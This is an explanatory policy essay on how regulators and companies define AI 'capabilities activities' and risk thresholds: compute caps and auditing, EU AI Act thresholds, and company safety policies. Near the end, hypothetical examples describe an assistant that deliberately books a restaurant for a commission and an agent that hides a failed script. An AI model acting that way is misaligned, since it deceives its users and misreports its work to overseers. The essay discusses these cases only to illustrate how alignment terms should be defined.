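Regulators would need to sort AI companies' work if they tried to slow progress by limiting the computation that goes into it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition that could do this:

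1. Substantially restricting capabilities activities must substantially slow AI progress.
2. This must remain true when companies change or relabel their work to avoid the restriction.
3. The definition must be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how it classifies an activity, even when they can't agree on how much the activity helps capabilities.

A rule that counted everything an AI company does would satisfy all three. Westover and Sheffield reject it because it would leave companies no computation for improving safety or for serving the public, and serving the public spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. Their definition therefore excludes some work, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", though they would drop either exclusion if it proved too hard to judge. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities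 work than miss something that speeds up AI progress. They are not much concerned with how the definition treats work that uses very little computation.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, show how such a definition would operate. A company would log every job on its chips, classify the jobs, publish the totals and have an independent auditor check them. Capabilities work would include any research with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also made AI safer, so an experiment like the one on debate would count. Their example shows how a company might move its computation elsewhere:

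| Use of computation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In a post presenting the same plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway speed-up in which AI improves AI) by a year.

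Among the hardest jobs to classify are those that answer customers' questions and produce answers the company later uses for training. Suppose a company spends 1,000 hours of chip time in March answering programmers' questions, and in June trains its next model on the best tenth of the answers. Dean and Larsen would count the part that feeds back into training as capabilities work, even if the company paraphrased the answers first. That part is 100 hours, but the company needed all 1,000 to find the best answers. Dean and Larsen also suggest that companies publish their totals every two weeks, so the March figures could be correct when published and wrong by June.

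To catch some errors, the company could publish descriptions of about 30 projects it classified as harmless, chosen at random in proportion to their computation. If a tenth of the computation in that group belonged to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including some of it (1 − 0.9^30). If the share were 2%, the chance would fall to about 45%. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even against companies trying to evade the rules. If that means 6% of all computation, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities work might actually be using 21%.

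An audited total above the cap would clearly show a violation. Whether the cap had slowed progress is a separate question. Westover and Sheffield's first requirement could fail even if every company complied, because ideas that need little computation might matter more than the two writers expect.

A rival approach limits which models a company may use for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) describe two versions, one allowing only models above a minimum age in months and the other allowing only models below a fixed level of capability. Checking a model's age is much easier than judging the purpose of an experiment. But someone still has to decide what counts as using a model for AI research, and the second version requires a measure of capability. They consider computation caps about as good or slightly better, and would ideally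 combine them with limits on models.

Cruder rules leave less room for argument. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies could be required to spend all their computation on inference (running models they have already trained) during a temporary pause. *AI breakout time*, a 2026 proposal for an enforceable pause, would start from a capability threshold and mentions freezing development at the existing frontier. Such a freeze would not require describing a dangerous ability in advance, but inspectors would still need to know whether a new model was beyond the frontier, and models such as GPT-4.5 and o3 rank differently on different measures.

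### Thresholds in European law

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", as judged by technical tools and methods. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, so a model can fall below it without changing if its competitors improve.

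As adopted in 2024, the Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters would reach the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens. No user could tell a version trained on 16 trillion tokens, which would fall below the threshold, from one trained on 17 trillion, which would exceed it.

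*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that training compute was still the best available first filter, because regulators can count operations early, outsiders can verify the count, and the count correlates with capability and risk. The paper also warned against using the count alone. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains why it has become a worse guide since. When legislators drafted the Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training computation, and more pretraining dependably gave a stronger model. Developers now rely much more on other methods, such as reasoning training and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

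The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. However, the list in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of computation, which describe what went into the model. Under Recital 111, an explanatory passage of the Act on the firm's site, thresholds should be strong predictors of capability and risk, but they can also reflect how many users a model may reach. Having many users can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable, so "capability" in the Act's thresholds partly means influence.

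The Act's code of practice comes closer to the distinctions evaluators use. The European Commission says its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary of the code, describes an appendix that distinguishes between risks from a model's capabilities and risks from its propensities. The capabilities include skill at cyberattack and at evading human oversight. The propensities include misalignment with human intent, lawlessness, discriminatory bias and "lack of performance reliability".

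An evaluator can test for the abilities on the first list by telling the model to try, but has to test for the tendencies on the second by watching what the model does unasked. Unreliability fits poorly on the second list because a model can be erratic through lack of skill. This may not matter for a legal checklist, since an erratic model is a risk whatever the cause, but a provider that finds this "propensity" still doesn't know how to fix it. The items are also only sources of risk to consider, so a provider can't tell from a word like "lawlessness" how many violations, in how many trials, would be too many.

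### Thresholds set by companies

Many AI companies have promised to stop deploying or developing models if "capabilities of concern" appear before adequate protections are ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such promises, along with the intention to test models in ways that don't underestimate their capabilities.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the "High" threshold for cyberattack at a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A model could do this by automating either entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A successful automated attack on a realistic, defended network would be good evidence that a model had met the threshold. But experts could disagree about what counts as reasonably well defended,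 and whether a model removes a bottleneck depends partly on what attackers can already do without it.

OpenAI may also treat a model as High when it can't rule out that the model qualifies, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex. This is sensible when underestimating a model could be disastrous. But the classification then depends on how thoroughly the company tests and how much doubt it tolerates, and outsiders can't easily check either.

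Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, criticises company policies for setting thresholds that are too vague and too hard for outsiders to verify. It proposes using earlier, narrower abilities as tripwires. For cyberattack, these might include finding a known flaw in an unfamiliar program, or moving from one computer to another on a test network. Tests for such abilities are easier to specify and repeat, but a model could acquire the dangerous ability without first acquiring any of the abilities chosen as tripwires.

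| Definition | What would show that the line had been crossed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on capabilities computation | An audited total above 15% | Much research serves several purposes |
| EU computation threshold | A count above 10^25 operations | It measures effort, not ability |
| EU "high impact capabilities" | Tests showing that a model matches the most advanced ones | The standard moves as other models improve |
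| EU code's propensities | Nothing, until someone sets a rate and a test | The list names risks without setting limits |
| OpenAI's "High" for cyberattack | A realistic automated attack, or failure to rule one out | Outsiders can't easily verify the judgement |

### Testing a term

A useful term separates cases that call for different responses. For example, one assistant might book the wrong restaurant by mistake, and another might do it to collect a commission. More knowledge would help only the first. "Intent alignment" distinguishes the two assistants, while "outcome alignment" groups them together.

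A technical term shouldn't settle the question people want to use it to discuss. If "capabilities research" meant anything that makes AI more useful, nearly all successful alignment research would be capabilities research by definition, and nobody would have learned anything about its effects. Defining "aligned" as having "beneficial goals" creates a similar problem when people disagree about what is beneficial, since each side can call its own preferred system aligned.

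Westover and Sheffield's third requirement suggests a test that people could run before adopting a definition. Give two experts who disagree about AI risk the same list of projects, have each classify them separately, and compare the results. The raw rate of agreement can mislead. If each expert puts 90% of the projects under capabilities at random, they will still agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

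κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

With observed agreement of 91%, κ is 0.5, so the experts have achieved only half of the possible improvement over chance. A low κ would suggest that the definition depends on the views of whoever applies it. Experts would agree perfectly about a rule that classified projects by the first letter of their names, so a high κ wouldn't show that the definition was good.

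Someone who uses a term should be able to name an observation that would make them withdraw it. For example, a person who calls an agent misaligned because it hid a failed script could say in advance that they would change their mind if the agent couldn't report such failures even when asked. If they would call the agent misaligned whatever it did next, they are expressing suspicion without predicting anything about its behavior.

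### The case against too much precision

Precise definitions can be wrong. In the eighteenth century, the chemist Antoine Lavoisier concluded that all acids contain a certain element, which he named oxygen, from the Greek for "acid-former". Hydrochloric acid turned out to contain none. Chemists could correct the theory because they had other ways to recognise an acid, such as its sour taste and its effect on vegetable dyes. If they had insisted that an acid was by definition a compound of oxygen, they would have had to say that hydrochloric acid wasn't an acid, and it would no longer have counted as evidence against the theory.

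Grietzer describes a once-popular view that the central problem with AI was teaching it a human utility function, and points out that people can be caring and helpful to their friends without fully knowing what those friends value. Researchers who had defined alignment as learning a utility function could easily have overlooked this. Vague words also have practical uses. A participant in one forum discussion thought "smarter than human" would be easier to rally around than any technical limit. Another agreed that it was the better slogan, even for people who actually wanted to enforce a limit on computation.

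Companies can game any definition or threshold that is precise enough to enforce. A developer near the EU threshold can stop training just below it and improve the model by other means. Kaplan similarly expects a limit on pretraining loss to push companies towards reinforcement learning. Dean and Larsen warn that companies could distort their reports without intending to deceive, for example by misclassifying capabilities work. Managers whose budgets depend on whether projects count as safety research will probably classify many projects that way.

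The risk that companies will game a definition is a stronger reason to keep updating it than to go without one. With no definition, a company can describe its work however it likes and no auditor can contradict it. The AI Act lets the Commission amend the Act's thresholds as the technology changes. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities work, but they think the exact boundary matters little so long as companies can't use permitted work to make large gains in capability. An auditor could look for such gains by checking whether a company's models had improved faster than its reported capabilities work would explain.
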